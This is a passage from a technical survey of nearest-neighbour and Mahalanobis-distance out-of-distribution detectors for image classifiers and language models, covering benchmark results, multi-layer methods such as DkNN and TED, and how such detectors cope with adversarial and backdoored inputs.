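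A random 1% of the training images works almost as well as the full set. With contrastive training, the average FPR95 was 39.18% with the sample and 38.47% with all the images. The sample takes up about 0.1 gigabytes. Searching it added no measurable time to the 7 milliseconds the network takes per image, while searching the full set added about 3 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10 for the sample, which kept *k*/*n*, and therefore the size of the neighbourhood, unchanged.

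### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, flagging inputs by k-NN distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier. Suppose a share *ε* of the inputs is OOD, and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at *z* is in-distribution is

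$$P(\text{in}\mid z)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{in}}(z)+\varepsilon\,p_{\text{out}}(z)}$$

The optimal classifier flags the input if this probability is below a chosen level. Since $p_{\text{out}}$ is not known in advance, the theorem assumes that it equals a constant $c_0$ wherever $p_{\text{in}}$ is low and zero elsewhere.

For example, let *ε* = 0.1 and $c_0$ = 0.5. At a point in the sparse region where $p_{\text{in}}$ = 0.05, the probability that the input is in-distribution is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.05), or 0.47. Where $p_{\text{in}}$ = 0.01, it is 0.15, and in dense regions it is 1. This probability never falls as $p_{\text{in}}$ rises, so flagging inputs with a low probability is the same as flagging those in sparse regions. In the k-NN density estimate derived earlier, low density means a large distance to the *k*-th neighbour, so a threshold on that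 distance gives the same decisions.

This equivalence holds for the estimated densities, which approach the true densities only as the reference set grows, with *k* also growing but more slowly.

The theorem assumes that OOD inputs occur only where the density is below a threshold, and the detector flags every input below that same threshold. The detector therefore catches every OOD input by assumption. However, the measured FPR95 values show that real OOD inputs often fall in regions that the detector accepts.

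Low density is also not always the best sign that an input is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single coordinate, in which in-distribution inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Using low density flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and gives an AUROC of 0.86, while treating larger values as more unusual gives 0.92. An input at −2 has low density, but it is about 400 times as likely under the in-distribution curve as under the OOD curve. However, there is no reason to treat the two sides differently without knowing where OOD inputs fall.

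### New classes with familiar features

Near-OOD inputs are much harder to detect. For the contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, the k-NN detector had an FPR95 of 38.83% when the OOD inputs were CIFAR-100 images, compared with an average of 11.07% on the five other collections. SSD+ did worse on CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 45.50%.

Li and colleagues argue that this weakness comes from training. A classifier learns to tell its training classes apart, and it may discard the features that distinguish them from everything else. They trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' vectors almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A k-NN detector would have the same difficulty, because a dog's vector would have many close neighbours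 among the cats'.

Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution. To find out how much information the features lack, they trained a linear classifier to separate in-distribution from OOD feature vectors in four ImageNet classifiers, using labelled examples of both. Even this classifier made many errors on difficult collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses.

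Relevant differences can also be hard to find among irrelevant ones. The researchers used OOD examples to select the principal directions that worked best for each OOD collection, and measured Mahalanobis distance only along those. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But in one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of difficult new classes, made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A k-NN distance adds up differences in all directions, so irrelevant differences can obscure relevant ones there too.

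Feature overlap shrinks only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues tested twelve models, and even the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, had more than 5% error from overlapping features on ImageNet-OOD. This is good evidence against a detector that works for every kind of input, but weaker evidence against using k-NN where most unusual inputs are far-OOD, since it detects many of those.

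*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that some apparent detection failures come from errors in the test data. In one test of a document classifier, memos counted as OOD even though the network had trained on them and they were in the reference data. Removing the memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC from 0.634 to 0.924 for k-NN and from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance.

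Balachandran presents this as compatible with the argument of Li and colleagues, which one of the corrected tests supports. When posts about Mac hardware were the unseen class in a collection of newsgroup messages, every detector without access to OOD examples had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples reached 0.882.

### Unusual inputs that the network still classifies correctly

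An input can also lie far from the reference set and still be classified correctly. Rainey and colleagues trained networks on synthetic radar images of ten kinds of target, with heavy random noise added to every training image. The k-NN detector flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise they tested. It also flagged between 45% and 94% of the synthetic images without added noise, although the networks classified most of these correctly.

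The detector flagged only 9–33% of real radar images of the same targets, but the networks classified these less accurately than the noise-free synthetic images. The researchers conclude that OOD detection cannot replace measuring accuracy. Under OpenOOD's convention for familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions, the flags on noise-free images would count as false alarms.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

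For a time, k-NN was among the strongest detectors that work on an already trained network. *COMBOOD* (2026) notes that k-NN had the best near-OOD and far-OOD results of any such method in OpenOOD's comparison, and claims to improve on k-NN in most tests. Versions of Mahalanobis distance with scaled vectors have since done better than k-NN on ImageNet.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) makes one change to the method of Lee and colleagues, scaling every vector to length one before computing the class averages and the covariance matrix. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD collections and reported the average FPR95.

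| Detector | Average over 44 classifiers | ResNet-50 with contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| k-NN | 48.9% | 47.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 95.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 44.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 63.7% |

The relative versions fit one more Gaussian to all classes together and subtract the distance to it, which is meant to help with near-OOD inputs. Mahalanobis++ had a lower average than k-NN for each of the 44 classifiers. On eight CIFAR-100 classifiers, it averaged 44.1% against 50.9% for k-NN. k-NN did better on only one of the eight, by less than 0.1 points.

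Müller and Hein explain the improvement by the lengths of the vectors. In many classifiers, lengths vary far more than the Gaussian assumption allows, both within and between classes, so one covariance matrix fits the classes badly. Inputs with short vectors also get low scores whether or not they are familiar. For example, a plain black picture often produces weak activations and therefore a short vector, so the ordinary Mahalanobis detector may accept it. In tests on 17 collections of simple artificial images such as noise, the ordinary detector failed on 5, 10 and 14 collections with three classifiers, while Mahalanobis++ passed every test.

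Scaling did not help every classifier. Some vision transformers trained with a particular mix of image changes and regularisation already had vectors of fairly similar length, and ordinary Mahalanobis distance was slightly better for two of them. Training also affects whether k-NN or ordinary Mahalanobis distance does better. Sun and colleagues found k-NN better on all four OOD collections for a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Müller and Hein tested several versions of the same architecture, and Mahalanobis distance did better on one of them, with an FPR95 of 25.7% compared with 54.3% for k-NN.

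The reason SSD+ did so badly on ImageNet in 2022 is less clear. Müller and Hein describe SSD+ as already using scaled vectors, so a lack of scaling may not be the reason. The two papers used different OOD collections, and their detectors may also estimate the covariance differently. The newer results at least show that detection with a Gaussian model can work well on a contrastively trained ResNet-50.

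The best detectors still do badly on some near-OOD images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. These images are likely to be difficult for detectors because the people who built ImageNet had accepted them as members of a known class.

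In tests of 21 detectors, including k-NN, on eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model with relative Mahalanobis++. A version of Mahalanobis distance with scaled vectors was the best detector for six of the eight classifiers, but its lead over the next-best detector was small (2.8 points for DINOv3). All the current detectors miss most of the OOD inputs, which matters much more on these images than the choice among them.

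Krumpl et al. (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, note that many detectors perform very unevenly on medical and industrial images. They cite evidence that methods based on distances between representations are more stable. For an ImageNet classifier, Mahalanobis++ now looks like a better default than k-NN. But k-NN needs no class labels, so it can also work with networks that do not classify.

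### How many alarms are correct

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector is much better than the one in the first section's example. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR95 of 11%, about the average for k-NN on CIFAR-10 with contrastive training.

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 89 |
| In-distribution | 9,900 | 495 |

Only 89 of the 584 alarms (about 15%) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, about 5% of the inputs would have to be out-of-distribution.

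Catching all 100 OOD inputs at the same threshold would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, because accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs still produces 495 false alarms. Accepting 99.9% of them would cut the false alarms to about 10. If the detector still caught 50 of the 100 OOD inputs, 83% of its alarms would be correct. FPR95 does not measure how many OOD inputs the detector catches at this stricter threshold, so an operator has to measure that separately.

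## Combining neighbour evidence from several layers

The k-NN and Mahalanobis detectors usually examine a single layer near the output. An input can look ordinary at that layer even if its representation changed in an unusual way across the earlier layers. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a truck, its nearest neighbours in the early layers may still be cats. Near the output, its nearest neighbours are trucks, perhaps close enough for a k-NN detector to accept it.

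The last layers may also lose the information that would reveal an unusual input. For example, whether an X-ray shows a pacemaker is of little use in recognising one lung disease, so a network trained for that task may discard this information by its last layers. An earlier layer may still represent the pacemaker clearly.

Whether an input's path through the layers is unusual depends on the paths that ordinary inputs take. In ResNet152, the neighbours of an ImageNet photograph rarely share its class before layer 142, so having neighbours from several classes at layer 50 is not evidence that an input is out-of-distribution. Multi-layer detectors differ mainly in what they record at each layer and how they compare it with the records of ordinary inputs.

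### Counting neighbours with other labels

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) present DkNN, a method that works with an already trained classifier and records the labels of an input's neighbours.

1. Store the representations of the training examples at every layer, together with their labels.
2. For a new input, find the *k* nearest training examples at each layer, using cosine distance.
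3. For each class, count the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label. This total is the input's nonconformity with that class.
4. Compute the same total for a calibration set of labelled inputs that the network did not train on, using each one's true class.
5. Define the support for a class as the share of calibration inputs whose total is at least as high as the new input's total for that class.
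6. Predict the class with the most support. The amount of support is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose the altered cat passes through three layers and *k* = 5.

| Layer | Labels of the five neighbours | Neighbours that are not trucks | Neighbours that are not cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cats, 1 truck | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 cats, 3 trucks | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 trucks | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 6 | 9 |

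Suppose also that 20 calibration inputs have the following totals: eight have 0, five have 1, three have 2, two have 3, one has 5 and one has 7. Only one of the 20 has a total of 6 or more, so the support for truck is 0.05. None has a total of 9 or more, so the support for cat is 0. DkNN therefore predicts truck with a credibility of 0.05. An ordinary truck with a total of 1 would have a credibility of 12/20, or 0.6, even though the two inputs could look the same at layer 3 alone.

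Papernot and McDaniel also define a prediction's confidence as 1 minus the support for the second-best class. For the altered cat, confidence is 1. High confidence with low credibility means that the input fits the predicted class badly and every other class even worse.

The operator can use the calibration set to choose a threshold without OOD examples. A detector that flags inputs with a credibility of 0.05 or less should flag at most about 5% of ordinary inputs. This is because an ordinary input's credibility is at least the support for its true class, and that support is 0.05 or less for only about 5% of ordinary inputs.

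Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN with *k* = 75 and 750 to 850 calibration inputs on small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs. DkNN's accuracy on ordinary test images was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. The next table compares DkNN's average credibility on unfamiliar images with the network's highest class probability.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average class probability | Average credibility |
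|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 33% | 18% |

These averages overstate the case for DkNN, because credibility is also lower than class probability on ordinary inputs. On those inputs, credibility spreads over the whole range from 0 to 1, while nearly all of the network's probabilities are above 0.8. Detection depends on how well each score separates ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* on 31 pairs of training data and unfamiliar images. DkNN had a higher AUROC than the highest class probability on 23 of them, often by a modest margin.

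DkNN can also correct some mistakes, because its prediction draws on early layers. One of three standard methods of altering images cut the networks' accuracy to between 1% and 5%, and DkNN raised it to between 75% and 94%. On images altered by another of these methods, DkNN's accuracy was only 14–18%.

The reasoning behind DkNN suits easy images best. Papernot and McDaniel argue that a misclassified input starts out in its correct class, so some layer must have moved it to the wrong one. On MNIST, most neighbours share an image's class even in the raw pixels, so a change of neighbours is easy to detect. For ImageNet photographs in ResNet152, all but the last layers would add nearly *k* to the total for every class, so counting labels could not show which layer moved an input to the wrong class.

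Storing the values from every layer also takes a lot of space. The CIFAR-10 classifier described in the first section has a layer with 65,536 coordinates, and its values for 50,000 training images would take up about 13 gigabytes. Papernot and McDaniel use an approximate search to find neighbours quickly in such layers.

### Adding up distances

A count of labels ignores how far away the neighbours are. An input could lie far from all training examples and still have neighbours of only one class. Bahri and colleagues therefore use the k-NN distance at each layer and ignore the labels. Their score for an input *x* over *M* layers is

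$$S(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\frac{r_k^{(l)}(x)}{\bar r_k^{(l)}}$$

Here $r_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the distance from *x* to its *k*-th nearest training example at layer *l*, and $\bar r_k^{(l)}$ is the average of this distance over the training examples, not counting any example as its own neighbour. The detector flags inputs with a high score.

Dividing each layer's distance by its typical value stops layers with large activations from dominating the score. Suppose an input's distances at three layers are 30, 4 and 0.9, and the typical distances are 25, 4 and 0.3. The ratios are 1.2, 1 and 3, so the score, which is their average, is 1.73. The plain sum of the distances is only 19% above its typical value, because the third layer hardly affects it.

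Bahri and colleagues also train the network with label smoothing, which replaces the usual target outputs of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with slightly less extreme ones, such as 0.91 and 0.01 with ten classes. Earlier work had found that this draws the members of each class closer together. Distances shrink for OOD inputs as well, but by less. For example, if the typical distance falls from 1 to 0.5 and an OOD input's distance falls from 2 to 1.6, the OOD input goes from twice to 3.2 times the typical distance. Bahri and colleagues prove that this ratio rises if the familiar region is convex and shrinks faster than the space around it.

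The tests used small networks with *k* = 1 and combined three or four layers, including the class scores. Label smoothing raised the AUROC on 26 of the 31 pairs. The table shows four of them.

| Training data | OOD data | Highest class probability | DkNN | Distances, no smoothing | Distances, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | MNIST | 0.697 | 0.854 | 0.969 | 0.997 |
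| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.633 | 0.615 | 0.573 | 0.598 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.725 | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.381 |

With smoothing, distances did better than DkNN on 20 of the 31 pairs, worse on ten and the same on one. An AUROC of 0.381 is worse than guessing and means that the network usually placed house numbers closer to its CIFAR-10 training examples than it placed new CIFAR-10 images. This is possibly because Bahri and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length one, so plain pictures such as house numbers may have scored low only because their vectors were short. Sun and colleagues, who scaled the vectors and used a larger network, detected most house numbers with the penultimate layer alone.

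The experiments offer little support for combining layers. Bahri and colleagues also ran their detector on single layers of the networks trained on Fashion MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of faces. On Fashion MNIST, averaging the layers improved the AUROC by at most 0.003 compared with the penultimate layer alone. On CelebA, averaging, which gives weak layers as much influence as strong ones, lowered the AUROC by 0.046 to 0.068 on all four OOD collections in the comparison.

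### Significance tests at each layer

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, return to neighbour labels but first establish what is normal at each layer. They take the ordinary inputs that the network assigns to a class and estimate the share of each label among their neighbours. If a new input has $k_i$ neighbours of class *i* and the usual share is $\pi_i$, its deviation at that layer is

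$$T=\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

Classes with no neighbours on the list add nothing to the deviation. Suppose the neighbours of inputs labelled truck are usually 80% trucks, 10% cats and 10% other classes. With *k* = 5, a list of four trucks and one cat gives a deviation of 0.7, while a list of one truck and four cats gives 6.9.

In an early layer, a truck's neighbours might usually be 20% trucks, 20% cats and 60% other classes. A list of one truck, one cat and three neighbours from other classes then has a deviation of 0. DkNN would count four of these five neighbours against the prediction "truck", even though the list is normal for a truck in that layer.

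The next step converts each deviation into a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs with the same predicted class that deviate at least as much. This puts all layers on the same scale. Raghuram and colleagues combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. For three independent layers with p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, the combined p-value is 0.02, which is stronger evidence than any one layer provides.

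Adjacent layers often share most of their neighbours, as in ResNet152, so their evidence is not independent. If three layers had identical neighbours and a p-value of 0.05 each, Fisher's method would count the same evidence three times and give a combined p-value of 0.006. Raghuram and colleagues set the final threshold using the combined scores of ordinary inputs, so this repeated counting need not cause extra false alarms. However, it still gives a long run of similar layers too much influence on the combined score.

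A second version of the method treats an input's deviations at all layers as the coordinates of a single point. It then uses nearest neighbours again to measure how far this point lies from the corresponding points for ordinary inputs. This can detect an unusual combination of deviations even if no single layer looks unusual. For example, an input with moderate deviations in both early and late layers could stand out if ordinary inputs may have one or the other but almost never both.

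For adversarial inputs, the score also uses the combined p-values for the other classes. If an image of a cat has been altered so that the network classifies it as a truck, it should look unusual for a truck but fairly normal for a cat. The score is therefore high when the combined p-value for some other class is much larger than the one for the predicted class.

Raghuram and colleagues compared detectors on MNIST against letters, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Their method did better than DkNN in every case but worse than a multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance. The comparison favoured Mahalanobis distance, which learned from OOD examples that an operator rarely has, although their classes differed from those in the test.

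### Ranking the nearest example of the predicted class

Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) detects backdoored inputs. Detectors that use only the end of the network have difficulty with these inputs because the attacker has trained the network to place them with the target class. According to *TED++* (2025), which builds on TED, backdoored inputs usually start near ordinary examples of other classes and shift towards the target class in deeper layers, whereas ordinary inputs stay within the neighbourhoods of their own class.

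At each layer, TED ranks the reference inputs by their distance from the new input and records the place of the nearest one that belongs to the predicted class. *TED-LaST* (2025) writes the result as one number per layer:

$$\big(K_1(x),\,K_2(x),\,\dots,\,K_N(x)\big)$$

A value of 1 means the input's nearest neighbour belongs to the predicted class. An outlier detector then looks for sequences unlike those of ordinary inputs.

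In the first section's example of stop signs with a yellow sticker, suppose the reference set has 1,000 signs, including 100 speed-limit signs. The ranks might be as follows.

| Layer | Ordinary speed-limit sign | Stop sign with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 310 |
| 2 | 2 | 240 |
| 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If a layer placed inputs without regard to class, the nearest speed-limit sign would rank about tenth on average. A rank of 6 in the first layer is therefore unremarkable, while a rank of 310 means the layer places the input well away from every speed-limit sign. Both signs have a rank of 1 at the last layer, so only the earlier ranks distinguish them.

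Ranks preserve some information that DkNN loses. With *k* = 75, DkNN counts 75 disagreeing neighbours whether the nearest speed-limit sign is 76th or 310th. But each rank depends on a single reference input, so one stop sign mislabelled as a speed-limit sign could reduce it to 1. Ranks also grow with the size of the reference set, so that size must stay the same for all inputs.

The reference set must not contain the attacker's examples. Otherwise, the nearest neighbour of a stop sign with a sticker could be another stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit, and the rank would be 1 from the first layer on. The defender therefore needs a small reference set from a trustworthy source instead of the original training data.

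### Local dimension and adversarial inputs

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate the intrinsic dimension around an input at each layer. They argue that ordinary inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, and that a small change to every pixel can push an input off this surface in any of a very large number of directions. The altered input's neighbours should then come from several surfaces, which raises the estimate.

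In one example, two points have the same number of neighbours within a given radius and the same average distance to them, but the estimated dimension is 1.5 around one point and 4.4 around the other. The estimate therefore separates two points that a density-based detector would treat alike.

The detector must be trained on examples of both attacks and ordinary inputs. Ma and colleagues altered images with a known attack method. They also made a noisy copy of each original, with random changes of the same size, so that the detector would not treat every small change as an attack. For each image, they estimated the dimension at every layer from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 ordinary images. They then trained a simple classifier on these estimates, one per layer, to separate the altered images from the ordinary and noisy ones.

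A neighbourhood of 20 is not very local in a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, because each class has only about ten members and the list must include other classes. The estimate then depends heavily on how the classes are arranged. For example, with *k* = 4, an ordinary input in a layer near the output might have two neighbours of its own class at distance 0.1 and two of other classes at distance 1. The estimator used by Ma and colleagues gives it a dimension of 0.9. An altered input that lies between classes, with neighbours at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, gets an estimate of 5.8. High values may therefore show that an input lies between classes, whether or not the data form smooth surfaces.

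The results by layer fit this reading. In the CIFAR-10 network, the estimates for altered images became distinguishable from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the output, where classes are furthest apart, and differed most at the class probabilities.

Ma and colleagues tested their detector on three image datasets, each altered in five ways. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to nearly 1 and was higher in all 15 cases than that of two rival detectors, used separately or combined. On CIFAR-10, a version trained only on the simplest alteration also detected the other four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.93.

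Local dimension did less well in later tests. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, examined conditions missing from the original experiments and concluded that it has limited ability to identify adversarial inputs. Raghuram and colleagues found that it performed poorly in nearly all their tests on such inputs. Its success seems to depend on how closely the altered images resemble those used to train the detector.

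### Inputs designed with knowledge of the detector

Most of these results come from inputs that were not designed to evade the detector. Attackers have defeated some of these methods by designing inputs with knowledge of the detector. Raghuram and colleagues cite evidence that most detectors available at the time failed against such inputs. *TED-LaST* is intended to make TED more robust to attackers who take TED into account.

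Ma and colleagues tested their own detector in this way, and it withstood nearly all the inputs. The result shows only that one approach failed, and a different approach might succeed.

AUROC averages over a fixed collection of inputs, whereas an informed attacker looks for inputs that the detector misses. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can therefore offer little protection against such an attacker. The published figures are still informative about accidental failures, such as a camera that sends the wrong kind of picture, and about attackers who do not know the detector exists.

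Requiring an input to look ordinary at several layers may make attacks harder. Measuring how much harder would take tests against attackers who know the complete method, including its layers and reference set.

### Whether any single layer is best

Researchers disagree about which layers of a network to use for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) argue in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that the best layer depends on the kind of out-of-distribution input. They trained small classifiers on chest X-rays and measured Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network.

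When artificial marks were added to X-rays, grey squares were easiest to detect in the earlier layers and white rings at a different depth. The weighted sum of layers that worked best for one mark worked worse for the other.

They then tested two realistic cases. In one, the network trained on X-rays without medical devices and the OOD images showed pacemakers. In the other, it trained only on male patients and the OOD images came from female patients. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet18, an 18-layer network.

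| Where the detector measures distance | Pacemakers | Female patients |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Sum over all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

The last hidden layer, the usual choice, was little better than guessing and slightly worse than the highest class probability (0.584 and 0.570). The best layer for pacemakers came after the 51st operation and the best for female patients after the 44th. The figures for the best layer are optimistic, because Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD images to find it. The sum without the last hidden layer did not require them to choose the best layer for each case, and it still did much better than the last hidden layer.

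By contrast, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found that most of the large pretrained image models they tested detected out-of-distribution inputs best at or near the last layer when only one layer was used. Intermediate layers helped mainly when combined with the last layer, and combinations of three to six layers worked best.

The benefit was greatest for CLIP, a model that learns to give pictures and their captions similar vectors. It can classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The detector scores how well a picture matches the phrases and flags pictures that do not match any of them well. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each intermediate layer's output through the model's final projection, computed the same score, and averaged the scores over the chosen layers. The table gives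 the average FPR95 on four OOD collections, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

| CLIP version | Last layer only | Combination of layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.3% | 30.7% |
| ResNet-50x4 | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.2% | 37.1% |

The gains were uneven. For ViT-B/16, combining layers lowered the FPR95 on Textures from 57.3% to 25.5% but raised it on SUN from 37.4% to 45.6%. ViT-L/14, the largest of the three transformer versions, gained almost nothing. Combining layers also helped with near-OOD images, lowering the FPR95 on two difficult collections from 79.7% to 66.7% and from 90.5% to 82.8%, but the detector still accepted most of these images as in-distribution.

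The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Anthony and Kamnitsas fit class averages and covariances separately at every layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues use confidence scores rather than neighbours or distances to training examples. They compute these scores by passing each layer's output through a final stage that was trained only on the last layer's output, which puts intermediate layers at a disadvantage. A k-NN detector with its own reference set at each layer would not have this problem, so their result does not show that the last layer is also best for such a detector.

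The tasks differ too. A network trained only to detect one condition in X-rays can discard most other details by its last layer. CLIP learns from captions about many subjects, so its last layer must represent much more. The OOD inputs in the X-ray study also show familiar medical conditions in unfamiliar circumstances, whereas most of the ImageNet tests use new kinds of content. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) likewise suggest that how useful intermediate layers are may depend on whether the content or the circumstances have changed.

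### Choosing layers without OOD examples

Lee and colleagues' multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance learns a weight for each layer from OOD examples. This works well when those examples resemble the inputs the detector later receives, but the experiments with squares and rings show that weights suited to one kind of input can make detection worse for another. This problem arises whether the OOD examples are real or artificial.

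Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose layers using only unlabelled familiar images. They compute the combined score of these images for each candidate set of up to five layers, always including the last. They sort the scores into a histogram with *B* bins and calculate its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin *b*. Entropy is low when most scores fall in a few bins. With four bins, an even spread gives 1.39, while 90% of the images in one bin and the rest spread evenly over the others give 0.43. The method uses the set of layers with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that tightly grouped scores for familiar images leave more room to separate unfamiliar ones.

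That assumption can fail, because a score that was the same for every input would have an entropy of 0 but detect nothing. The rule did better than several others, but choosing layers at random gave similar results on average, though with much more variation between choices. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining layers rather than from how they are chosen. Meza De la Jara and colleagues claim the best average results on Pascal-VOC too, a second collection of familiar images, but in their own figures a combination of two existing methods does slightly better, with an FPR95 of 26.7% against 27.0%.

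Another option is to keep several layers and put their scores on a common scale. Bahri and colleagues do this by taking the ratio of each distance to its typical value, and Raghuram and colleagues by converting deviations into p-values. Both steps need only familiar inputs. However, averaging the scores can make it harder to detect an input that is unusual at only one layer. If the ratio is 3 at one of four layers and 1 at the others, the average is only 1.5.

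Anthony and Kamnitsas instead split the network into four parts, give each part its own detector, and flag an input if any detector does. On pacemakers and female patients together, this had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on familiar and OOD images) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single weighted sum of layers. They used the OOD images to help choose the thresholds and call the result an upper bound on what is attainable.

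Several detectors also produce more false alarms than one. If each of four detectors accepts 95% of familiar inputs and their errors are independent, all four accept only 81%. Each would have to accept about 98.7% to keep the total at 95%. In practice, errors from different layers overlap, so the acceptance rate each detector needs is between 95% and 98.7%. An operator can set the threshold without OOD examples. After putting the scores on a common scale, the operator takes the highest of the four scores for each held-out familiar input and sets one threshold that accepts 95% of these maximum scores.

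## Neighbour-based detection for language models

Detectors for text measure the same distances as detectors for images, but language models raise three new problems: which vector should represent a text, which texts should form the reference set, and what a large distance means.

### One vector for a whole text

Most detectors need one vector per text, not one per token. They can use the last token's vector, average the vectors of all tokens, or pass the text to a separate sentence encoder, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

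Averaging token vectors can hide a short unusual passage. If a harmful instruction takes up 20 tokens of a 1,000-token document and shifts only those tokens' vectors, each by a distance of 1, the average moves by at most 0.02. Averaging can also make short texts look unusual whatever their content. If token vectors varied independently around a common mean, the average of 4 tokens would typically lie five times as far from that mean as the average of 100. The last token's vector avoids both problems but may depend heavily on how the text ends, for example with a question mark or a full stop.

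### What counts as in-distribution

The training data of a large language model cover almost every subject, and developers rarely publish them. They are also too large to store as vectors. At 4,096 numbers per text and four bytes per number, a billion texts would need about 16 terabytes per layer.

An operator therefore has to choose a reference set, such as a month of ordinary requests to one service. An input is then "in-distribution" if it is similar to those requests. For example, a detector for a bank's assistant might have three targets.

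| What happens | Unusual topic | Harmful request | Unreliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a poem about the sea | Yes | No | No |
| A customer asks how to hide stolen money in an account | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A customer asks a routine loan question and the model makes an arithmetic error | No | No | Yes |

Distance from the reference set measures how unusual a text is, so it can detect harmful requests or unreliable answers only if they tend to lie far from the reference texts.

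### Detecting a change of topic

Distance-based detectors work best for detecting a change of topic. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) applied them to pretrained language models in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, without training the models further on the in-distribution texts. They tested eight pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets. When the OOD texts came from a different domain, detection was nearly perfect, with an FPR95 of 0% in many cases, and much better than with fine-tuned versions of the models.

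In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the clean cluster that pretrained models form for each domain. Fine-tuning for a task breaks the cluster up, leaving gaps where OOD texts can fall. They also found that nearly all detectors did extremely well when the reference set contained mathematics problems and the OOD texts were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking.

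Detection is much harder when the topics are close. In Balachandran's test with newsgroup messages, detectors given no OOD examples could barely distinguish posts about Mac hardware from the familiar classes. These methods therefore suit an operator who wants to keep a service on its subject, but they are less useful for detecting a new question within that subject.

### How "Trust the Typical" models acceptable text

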